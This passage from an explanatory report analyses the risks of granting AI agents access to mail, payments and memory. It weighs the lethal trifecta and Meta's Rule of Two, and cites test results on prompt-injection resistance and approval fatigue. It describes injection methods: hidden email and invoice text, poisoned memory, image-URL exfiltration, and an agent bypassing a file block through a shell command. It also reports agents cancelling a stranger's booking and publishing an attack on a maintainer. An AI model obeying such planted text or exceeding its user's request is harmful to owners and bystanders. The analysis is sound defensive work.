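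| 10% | −$13,200 | +$4,200 | $0 |

Read-only access is never far from the best choice, while full access is the best option when a hijack is unlikely and by far the worst when one is likely. The two have the same expected value when the chance of a hijack is about 1.1% a year. If the agent met 200 independent attempts a year, full access would come out ahead only if fewer than about 1 in 18,000 attempts succeeded. At the 63% annual chance of a hijack from the previous calculation, full access would lose about $120,000 on average, and read-only access would still be worth about $1,500.

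This result depends largely on two assumptions. One is that the read-only agent cannot send text out. If it can also open web pages, an attacker might use it to pass on a password-reset link, and the possible loss is $200,000 again. At the highest hijack rate, read-only access would then be worth −$15,300, which is worse than full access because the developer runs the same risk but saves fewer hours.

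The other assumption is the time saved. If the chance of a hijack is 10%, read-only access has to save at least 16 hours a year to beat no access, and owners can easily overestimate how much time it saves. Franco thought sorting his receipts by hand would have taken hours, but he doubted he would ever have done it. When an agent does a job the owner probably wouldn't have done otherwise, the benefit is the value of the result, not the hours the job would have taken. For Franco, that was cancelling a few subscriptions sooner.

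### Why the worst case comes first

The example suggests that the owner should first restrict or refuse any grant of access whose worst outcome she could not recover from, and then choose among the remaining options by expected benefit. The argument for this order has four premises, some stronger than others.

Each owner gets a single outcome rather than the average of all the possible ones. If a hundred developers choose full access over read-only access, each with a 1% yearly chance of a hijack, then in a typical year ninety-nine are $2,100 better off than they would have been with read-only access, and one is about $193,000 worse off. The average slightly favours full access, but if the loss closes that one developer's business, she has no later years in which to earn it back. The chance of ruin doesn't by itself rule out full access, because sensible people accept small chances of ruin,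 as they do when they drive to work. Driving is reasonable because the chance is known to be very low.

Nobody can tell the owner how likely her agent is to misinterpret her or be hijacked. She can find figures for how well a model codes or answers questions, but Schneier and Raghavan (2026) observe in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* that no major benchmark measures whether an AI does what its user means. They propose one, named after the genies in stories who grant a wish as worded and not as intended. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, also doubts that better wording can solve the problem. He said that no system can prevent this kind of misinterpretation "in the near term", according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Researchers have measured how often hijacks succeed, but those rates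 describe particular attacks on particular models, and the owner may face a different attack.

The worst case is easier to estimate than its probability. The developer lists what the agent can reach and asks what a hostile person would do with it, so she doesn't have to predict the model's behaviour. She will probably miss something, such as an old token on her disk. She can find it by searching further, although searching her own accounts won't help her estimate the chance of a hijack.

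Limiting the worst possible loss often requires little sacrifice. In the example, read-only access takes 50 more hours of the developer's time a year but cuts the loss from a hijack from $200,000 to $5,000. The premise that the sacrifice is small is the one most likely to be wrong, because some jobs can't be done without the dangerous permission. In those cases, following the rule means not giving the agent the job.

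The Guardian's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’ results in a website breach* (2026) disputes that caps work at all. It calls guardrails naive because the point of giving a program a task is that it gets around obstacles, and it will treat external constraints as more obstacles. This is a good argument against written instructions and checks that the agent can influence, but a weaker one against withholding access. The article's own remedy is to give up abilities such as logging in with passwords and making payments. As Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science, "A boundary an agent can talk its way around isn't an effective boundary". A cap can still fail, though, if the ordinary software that enforces it has flaws.

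A more practical objection is that the rule would leave the owner with nothing useful, because almost any grant of access can lead to disaster if one imagines a long enough chain of events. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, raised a version of this worry in Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?* She said that to plan a birthday party, an agent needs your contacts, your calendar, your credit card and control of your browser. A cautious owner would therefore have to plan the party without the agent.

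The possible loss should include only what the agent could do with its permissions before the next step depends on another person or a control outside its reach. A chain of events that also requires the bank to ignore its own fraud checks is possible, but it should be counted in the average loss instead. The cap doesn't have to be zero, so if the developer could lose $5,000 without closing her business, she can set the cap at $5,000.

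Many jobs can be divided between the agent and its owner. An agent that can see which evenings are free can suggest dates and restaurants for the party, and its owner can make the booking and invite her friends. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who argued against Whittaker, gave the example of opting out of all the data brokers with a six-word prompt. That job may need little more than a name and contact details, which the brokers probably already have, so it could easily satisfy the rule.

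The rule excludes some useful grants of access. Under it, the developer can't let an agent run the client's live shop unattended, even if the agent would probably do this well for years. An owner who follows the rule will sometimes make less money than one who took the risk and was lucky.

### Losses that fall on other people

Much of the $200,000 in the example would be the client's money. An average that combines the developer's saved hours with the damage to the client's shop doesn't show that the benefit and the loss fall on different people. The developer can accept a possible loss of her own, but she cannot accept one for the client without asking.

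The Australian gym case shows how easily an owner can end up doing so. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) describes how Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, asked his OpenClaw agent whether it could move him to the top. Although he had only asked a question, the agent tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. The gym's software allowed it, and the agent then told Andrew that he was now third.

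An agent can damage someone's reputation, which is hard to repair. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes how an OpenClaw agent researched Scott Shambaugh and published an attack on him after he rejected its contribution to Matplotlib, a code library he helps maintain as a volunteer. The agent's owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. That hardly excuses the attack, since the owner had decided how much oversight there would be.

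Schneier argues that responsibility stays with people. He and Sanders write that AI agents are agents of "the person or organization that deploys them", and that the law should treat them that way. Most of their examples are companies, such as Air Canada, which argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. If the developer runs OpenClaw on her own laptop, she is clearly the person who deploys it. With a service like Muse, it is less clear whether the owner or Meta deploys the agent. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) also objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it deflects responsibility from whoever wrote the prompt, though he adds that the prompt's writer is often the AI company itself.

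The law is less settled. According to TNW's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, Australian technology lawyer Hayden Delaney said that the user, the agent software's designer, the model's developer and the operator of the vulnerable system might each be liable for the gym incident. He thinks liability depends on what the user authorised and which risks anyone could reasonably anticipate. The Guardian article proposes that, if nobody can work out whether the user or the company was at fault, the victim should be able to claim the full amount from either.

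Under California's AB 316, a person sued over harm from an AI they developed, modified or used cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously, but can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. As more incidents become public, owners will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the next one.

An owner may sometimes expose others to risk, as people who keep dogs do every day. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School uses dogs to explain liability for agents in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. Society tolerates the Pomeranian partly because it can do little damage and partly because its owner is liable for that damage. Negligence law has a similar standard. Aaron Rieke,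 a former US Federal Trade Commission official, said that a claimant generally has to show, among other things, a failure to take reasonable precautions, as reported in Keith's *Panel: AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (2026).

For the developer, reasonable precautions depend on whether she can ask the people affected. She can tell her clients which agent would read their messages and what it could do with them, and block its access to the mail of anyone who refuses. Clients accept a share of the risk only if they are told and agree, even if she would pay for any damage afterwards. She can't ask a stranger on a waiting list or a volunteer on the other side of the world, so when an action affects people like them, it is safest for the agent to prepare it and for her to complete it.

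## Combinations of access that let an attacker steal or act

In the mailbox example, letting a read-only agent open web pages raised the possible loss in a hijack from $5,000 to $200,000. A hijacked agent that can read mail but can't pass it on can do only limited damage, and one that can only browse has nothing of the owner's to pass on. Security researchers have published two short rules for spotting dangerous combinations of permissions in advance.

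### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison warned against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to send the data to an attacker.

A single grant can supply all three. If the developer lets her agent read and send email, strangers can write to it, and it can read her clients' messages and forward them. Willison gives the example of an email that asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. He also describes a GitHub connector that let agents read bug reports that strangers could post publicly, open the owner's private projects, and publish proposed code changes where an attacker could see them.

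The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker can put text where the agent will read it.
2. The agent may follow instructions in that text, and nobody can reliably prevent this.
3. While following them, the agent can read the owner's private data.
4. The agent can send what it reads to a place the attacker can see.

If all four conditions are true, an attacker can steal the data. The owner can't change how the model treats text, so Willison concludes that the owner has to remove the agent's access to untrusted content, its access to private data or its ability to send data out.

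Anyone can email the developer's agent, and attackers have also started planting instructions on public web pages. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written by Ross McKerchar and published by the security company Sophos, cites a Google study of a large archive of these pages. Google found planted instructions ranging from pranks to attempted data theft, and malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These were attempts, not successful thefts, and McKerchar notes that the best-known attacks are still researchers' demonstrations. So attackers do plant instructions, but the developer can't tell from these findings how often anyone will try this on her.

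Restricting one tool may not stop a hijacked agent from reading private data, because another tool may give it access to the same data. Passwords are often kept in files that a project leaves out of its shared code, and Google's coding tool Antigravity refused to open such files. In a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, the model instead ran a command that displayed the contents of one. Private data is out of a hijacked agent's reach only if none of its tools can get to it.

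The premise that the agent can send data out is true more often than owners expect. The most disputed premise is that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection.

### Can anyone reliably prevent prompt injection?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One defence repeated the owner's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. They got past it by presenting their own task as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the owner wanted.

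Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks written by people in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code, though Willison wanted more independent confirmation (*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*).

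Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, made up of teams of AI agents that try out wordings, see how the target model responds, and share notes on what worked. The teams tried to make the target use a tool unrelated to its task, such as recording somebody's vital signs while booking a tutoring session. The researchers chose harmless goals because a model that refuses to steal passwords when it recognises theft might still follow a stranger's instructions that look innocent. The attacks reliably succeeded, even against models that earlier tests had rated as robust, and more capable attackers succeeded more often.

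The experiment probably overstates the danger to an individual owner. Harmless goals should be easier to achieve than theft, and the researchers switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. The swarm also received a score after every attempt. An attacker who emails the developer gets no such feedback, although he could practise on his own copy of the same product. Still, low success rates against human attackers don't mean that the problem is solved. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, reports that an average of 19.6% of attack runs succeeded across the models it covered, some of them old.

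There is also a theoretical argument that training can never provide a guarantee. It comes from three independent researchers, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model converts the owner's text and a stranger's text into the same kind of numbers. Imagine the best possible detector, which sees only those numbers and has to say who wrote the text, when both writers are equally likely. Its error rate is:

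lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how well the numbers separate the two writers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If TV is 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. The error is zero only if the two sets of numbers never overlap. They must overlap for single words, because "send" becomes the same numbers whoever wrote it. At later stages, where the model has combined each word with its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it, so their result is less conclusive than they suggest. It also concerns what can be guaranteed and doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed.

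The result doesn't apply to controls outside the model, such as ordinary software that decides which tool calls to allow. This fits Willison's advice to remove a capability rather than rely on the model's judgement.

By late 2026, the best models no longer fit Willison's 2025 claim that a model would very probably obey a malicious web page. But his conclusion needs only the weaker claim that nobody can rule out a successful attack, which is still true. An owner who leaves all three capabilities in place is relying on each attack being unlikely to succeed, and the previous section showed how quickly repeated attempts raise the chance that one will.

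### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a broader rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs".
- **B:** it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- **C:** it "can change state or communicate externally".

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties "within a session", to avoid the most serious consequences of an attack. A new session starts with a fresh context window, which doesn't contain the earlier text.

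Meta accepts that some jobs need all three properties in one session. In that case the agent "should not be permitted to operate autonomously" and at a minimum needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

Meta explains the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches old mail for context and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The owner can stop this attack by removing any one of the three properties, but gives up something different each time.

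**Private data and sending, without untrusted content (BC).** Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It can still search old mail and reply by itself. But it ignores new customers, invoices from unfamiliar companies and delivery notices, which are probably the messages the developer most wants help with. An attacker's text can also still reach the bot if the attacker takes over a friend's account or a friend forwards a malicious newsletter.

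**Untrusted content and sending, without private data (AC).** Email-Bot works away from the real inbox, for instance in a test environment. This makes it almost useless to someone who wants help with her existing mail, because it can't check what she promised a client last month. The arrangement might suit a new address for public enquiries, where the agent answers questions about prices and opening hours. But the enquiries will soon include names, budgets and complaints, so the owner would have to clear the mailbox regularly to keep it free of private data.

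**Untrusted content and private data, without free sending (AB).** Email-Bot reads everything, but it can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. It can still summarize, search and draft for its owner, but she has to spend time checking, and replies that need a check no longer go out while she sleeps.

For most people with one mailbox, restricting what the agent can send is the least disruptive option. Checking every draft is safer than limiting the agent to a list of trusted recipients, because a hijacked agent could still send one client's letters to another client on the list. Even if the agent can't send anything, the false bank details from the earlier example could still appear in a summary. Meta counts such misinformation as a lesser consequence that its rule doesn't prevent.

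### Theft and other kinds of damage

The trifecta is about data theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that it leaves out other, nastier results of prompt injection, and he welcomed Meta's addition of changing state.

In CNA's *What’s an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*, Heng Chuansong of the security company Cloudsine describes a test of an agent that pays invoices in a simulated banking environment. His team hid instructions in white text on an invoice, and the agent followed them and redirected the money, although the system was not considered especially vulnerable. The attack didn't require learning any secret, so an owner who used only the trifecta could have concluded that such an agent was safe if it held no private data. Under the Rule of Two, the agent has all three properties, because a bank account is a sensitive system and a payment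 changes state.

Every agent that has the trifecta also breaks the Rule of Two, but some agents break the rule without having the trifecta. The Rule of Two is therefore the better default for an agent that can act. The trifecta is still a useful quick check for an agent that only reads and answers.

Some critics think even Meta's rule is too permissive, because an agent that reads untrusted content and can take actions can do damage without access to private data. One design Meta permits is a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms on any site, with no access to its owner's accounts. If an attacker hijacked it, it could harm other people by submitting hundreds of false bookings or posting abuse on a forum.

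This objection is right, but the owner can deal with much of it by interpreting "sensitive systems" to include any system where a wrong action would hurt somebody, even if it contains nothing secret. That would include the gym's booking system from the earlier case. For open web forms, she could let the agent read the pages while she submits the forms herself.

### Memory carries an injection into later sessions

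Meta's condition applies to one session at a time, so it can fail if saved information carries over to the next session. Suppose the developer's agent spends Monday researching code libraries. It reads untrusted web pages but has no access to her accounts. One page contains a hidden sentence saying that the developer wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address, and the agent saves this as a preference. On Tuesday the agent works only with her invoices and is allowed to send mail. The only untrusted content it reads that day is the preference saved on Monday, which the software loads into its context.

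Each session satisfies the rule, but the attack still succeeds. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes the typical attack as one in which untrusted content enters memory and the agent later retrieves it through a channel it trusts. OpenClaw agents can update their own memory files, according to *Beyond Similarity* (2026). TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that the security company Forcepoint has described how hidden text on a web page can become a "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later in an unrelated task.

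A security researcher, in a commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asked whether Meta's "change state" includes the agent's internal state. If it does, an agent that reads strangers' mail, has access to private data and can write to its own memory breaks the rule, even if it can't send anything. If it doesn't, the rule allows that agent, and an attacker could get around the rule by planting a note in the agent's memory.

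The owner should treat anything the agent saves while reading untrusted content as untrusted too. She can switch memory off for web research, or give the research agent a separate memory that her mail agent never loads. If the product allows neither, she should count all sessions that share a memory as one session. The same applies to a shared folder, since a text file that one agent saves and another opens works like a memory.

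McKerchar compares a poisoned memory to a backdoor that loads every session and recommends logging and reviewing what agents write to memory. Reviewing helps catch obvious commands, but a false preference may look just like a true one. An owner who suspects a hijack should therefore clear or restore the memory as well as revoke the tokens.

### Outgoing channels that owners overlook

An agent that can't send email may still be able to send data to an attacker. Willison points out that any web request can carry data, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the owner clicks. This is possible because the address of a page or image can contain text. If a hijacked agent puts a client's name into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the attacker can read the name in the server's log as soon as anything loads the image, while the owner sees only a picture or perhaps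 nothing.

In May 2026 Willison reported that researchers had shown how an attacker could steal files through emails that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork sent to its own user. The agent could send these emails without approval, and they could include images from outside servers. Opening an email made the user's software request the images from those servers, so data could reach an attacker even though the user was the only recipient.

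Product makers often respond with an allow-list, a list of web addresses that the agent's software may contact. This is a hard limit, but the list can be wrong. Willison has collected several cases in which researchers found a gap in an allow-list. In some, a listed address belonged to a legitimate service where an attacker could also open an account and collect data. In another, a listed address's registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy it.

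Rules about which links an agent may follow have also had gaps. One researcher got a Claude chatbot to reveal its user's name, home city and employer through which links it followed on his website. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

Allow-lists are still worth using, because they block the easy routes and make an attacker search for a mistake. Short lists are safer than long ones, and giving the agent no network access is safer still. A service where strangers can upload files or receive messages shouldn't be on the list unless the job needs it.

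### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a ready-made version of this restriction, and it sets a hard limit. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and the company began offering it to personal accounts in June.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits the ways an attacker can get data out. ChatGPT reads copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored instead of visiting the live pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network for an attacker to log. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, adds that ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers and can't download files for analysis. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to outside services, and blocks changes to connected apps, when either conflicts with its protections. Agent mode and deep research, which produces long reports from many sources,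 don't work.

OpenAI acknowledges that a stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain a prompt injection, which may make an answer wrong. Memory works as before, so the problem of Monday's note remains. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a developer who turns it on to protect her chats still leaves her laptop exposed if she lets Codex use the internet. She can also turn the setting off for a single chat, and a hijacked answer could encourage her to do so. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that theft is impossible, and mentions enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

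Willison approves of the design because no AI model enforces it. He also infers that ChatGPT without it is not robustly protected against a determined attacker. OpenAI says the setting is for people who handle sensitive data, not everyone, which is reasonable given how much it disables. With agent mode off, the owner has something close to an ordinary chatbot, which can discuss a confidential contract with her but can't run errands.

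### When the job needs all three

The most serious practical objection is that people buy personal agents for this combination of powers. An agent that reads incoming mail, knows its owner's plans and makes bookings has all three properties. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), OpenClaw does too. McKerchar calls this "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says companies have seen trials fail because they restricted their agents too much.

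Many jobs can be split into steps so that an agent never has all three properties at once. Meta gives the example of an agent that browses the internet without access to anything private, then permanently loses its ability to communicate outside before it opens private systems. The developer could have an agent look up hotel prices, lose its outside access in the same way, and then compare the prices with her calendar and show her the best dates. She would make the booking herself.

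Another solution is to split the work between two agents. *Twin Agent* (2026) proposes an Explore Agent that reads the untrusted material and passes short, restricted hints to a Safe Agent, which takes the actions. If the developer's first agent could pass on only a number of days, a malicious email might still cause the shop to promise delivery in 90 days, but it couldn't get a request for the server login through to the second agent. The protection depends on how tightly the hints are restricted, because an agent that can pass on free text can pass on the attacker's instructions. McKerchar reports that no mainstream agent program had adopted a comparable design when he wrote in 2026, so most individuals can only approximate this by running two separate agents and copying the few necessary facts from the first to the second by hand.

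The remaining option is to require the owner's approval. Meta admits that this works badly for background jobs, where interrupting the owner is disruptive or ineffective. People also approve things without reading them. If a job needs all three properties, runs unattended and could cause a loss the owner can't accept, there is no way under either rule to make it safe, so she has to do without it.

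Neither rule protects against mistakes either, as Meta acknowledges. Shane Mac's bank balances reached his company's Slack without an attacker being involved. A pair of bots that could read private data and post messages, but had no exposure to untrusted content, would comply with the Rule of Two and could make the same mistake.

### A test for any set of grants

To test a set of grants, the owner makes three lists:

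1. **What could a stranger have written that this agent will read?** She includes emails, web pages, shared files, skills by other people, and memories saved during earlier untrusted work.
2. **What could the agent read or change that would hurt her or somebody else?** She includes whatever its grants unlock, such as passwords on the disk.
3. **How could the agent send something out or change something?** She includes web requests, images, links, posts and payments as well as messages.

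If any of the three lists is empty, the set passes. If all of them have entries, she has to empty one with a hard limit, approve each outgoing or lasting action herself, or refuse the job. Agents that share a memory, a folder or a chat count as one agent.

The developer is considering three jobs:

| Job and grants | Strangers' text | Sensitive access | Ways to send or change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
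| Receipt finder: reads all mail, opens web pages, lists receipts in its answer | Emails, web pages | Whole mailbox | Web requests, images and links in the answer | Fails |
| Price researcher: browses and fills in forms, with no logins, private files or memory | Web pages | None | Web requests, forms | Passes |
| Refund clerk: reads complaints and issues refunds of up to $50, but can't send messages or see other customer data | Complaints | Payment account | Refunds | Fails |

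A malicious email could make the receipt finder put private text into a web address, even though it can't send or delete mail. The agent doesn't need the web to find receipts, so the developer can empty the third list by switching off browsing and setting the software to show answers as plain text, without images or clickable links. If the product has no such settings, she can export the receipts to a folder and give the agent only that folder, so that it has access to far less that is worth stealing.

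The price researcher passes as long as she doesn't tell it anything confidential. If she pastes in a client's budget so it can find suitable offers, the second list is no longer empty, and any site it visits could contain text designed to extract the figure. Either way, it could submit a false form to someone else's website, so she should block forms unless the research requires them.

The agent that issues refunds would pass a test based only on the trifecta, since it has no private data worth stealing and no way to send any. But a customer could write a complaint that tells it to refund fifty other orders. The daily limit from the earlier refund example would cap the loss, but the agent would pass the test with or without it. If the agent instead prepares each refund for the developer to issue, she still saves most of the time, but she needs to compare the amount with the order before issuing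 it.

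## Who checks each action: the model, the user or an automated reviewer

If the agent prepares each refund and the developer issues it, the shop is protected from a wrong amount only if she notices the error. Any check depends on the checker noticing mistakes, so it matters who checks and what they tend to miss.

Up to three parties may check an action before it takes effect. The model may refuse to make the tool call, the owner may reject it at an approval prompt, and an automated reviewer may block it. The reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks each action in place of the owner. Any of the three can misunderstand the action, and an attacker can sometimes persuade them to allow it.

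A hard limit, such as an access token that doesn't cover sending email, applies equally to good and bad uses of a permission. If the token does cover sending, the mail provider will deliver an invoice even when the agent has chosen the wrong invoice or the wrong client. Owners therefore need someone or something to judge each action that could be right on one occasion and wrong on another.

| Check | What it can miss |
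|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | A hidden instruction that looks like part of the task, or a shortcut that seems helpful |
| The owner's approval | One harmful request among many routine ones, or an effect that the prompt doesn't show |
| An automated reviewer | Whether the owner really agreed to this action, or an action that the product never sends for review |
| A hard limit | Any harmful action that the limit permits |

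OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files and network addresses it can use, and it needs permission for anything outside. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in which a separate agent answers these permission requests instead of the owner, while the sandbox's restrictions stay the same.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the same work would have produced 720 prompts.

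### Testing whether models resist hidden instructions

A hijack fails if the model recognises the hidden instruction and ignores it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this, which the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In auto mode, an automated reviewer checks Claude Code's actions.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested models on 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done the user irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

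| Model and setting | Automated reviewer | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | Yes | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | No | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | Yes | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access | No | 19.03% |

The Claude results mostly measure the models rather than the reviewer. Only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded without a reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts with full access and 42 with Auto-review.

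The comparison between the two companies is less certain. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review afterwards. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, which lacked the protections built into each company's browser extension. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the table.

### What zero successes can prove

An attack that never succeeded in a test may still succeed sometimes. As in the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, statisticians usually look for the p that would produce it 5% of the time:

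(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, np must be about 3, which gives:

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 720 independent attempts with no success, the bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%.

But the attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and a repeat tells us less than a new scenario would. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. A standard approximation covers the cases in between:

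effective number of attempts = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always have the same outcome. If ρ is 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.3%.

If 20 different attacks reached the developer in a year, her chance of at least one hijack would be 8% at a success rate of 0.4% and 56% at a rate of 4%. These are the highest success rates that fit the test results, and the true rate could be far lower.

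Both bounds also apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test, and attackers have good reason to try others. In the 2025 experiments by Nasr and colleagues, known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, but more than 95% of the time after a search program adapted them. The more than 500 participants in an online competition also found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other.

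Recent models resist attacks better, but attackers still benefit from adapting, as Google DeepMind showed in a 2026 test with teams of attacking agents. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had carried out a successful attack. Unlike the attacks in that test, it made the agent run harmful code without obeying a hidden instruction.

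So the zero is good evidence that ordinary prompt injections will usually fail against these models, but much weaker evidence that an attack prepared for this particular product would fail.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Prompts are useful only if users notice the harmful requests, and the approval rate doesn't measure that. A careful user would also approve 97 out of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

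To study how users respond to approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest.

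The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after approving many harmless ones. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

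The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so adding a tired person's review would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point.

These percentages may not apply directly to the developer. Anthropic ran the study and also sells the reviewer. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they were probably less careful than she would be with her client's shop. And because the researchers had inserted the dangerous command, it may have had little to do with the task, which would make it easier to catch for a reviewer that compares actions with requests. When an agent oversteps by itself, the action usually looks more like part of the job.

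Still, Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automated review is better than constant prompts, but points out that it missed 11% of the commands. Users' settings support his view of constant prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

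Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the protection. An owner who gets too many prompts may therefore end up with fewer checks than one who got only a few from the start.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for whole tasks, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap may exist because users can reject a plan over a matter of taste or to add a detail. But the gap also suggests that people pay more attention when asked what the agent should do than when asked repeatedly to approve individual commands.

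Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

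Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety system flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions per 100,000. Auto mode's apparent advantage would then disappear. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer than manual approval, but it can't establish that.

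### How an automated reviewer decides

Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design.

The software lets the agent take read-only actions, such as searching a folder, without review. It also allows edits inside the project folder, on the theory that the user can inspect them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the reviewer unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them.

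The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also leaves out the tool results, because an attacker's text would appear there. Suppose instructions in an email lead the developer's agent to try to send her saved passwords to an outside address. The reviewer never reads the email, but it can see that she asked for a new delivery time and that the agent is about to send out her passwords. A separate program scans the tool results for hidden instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

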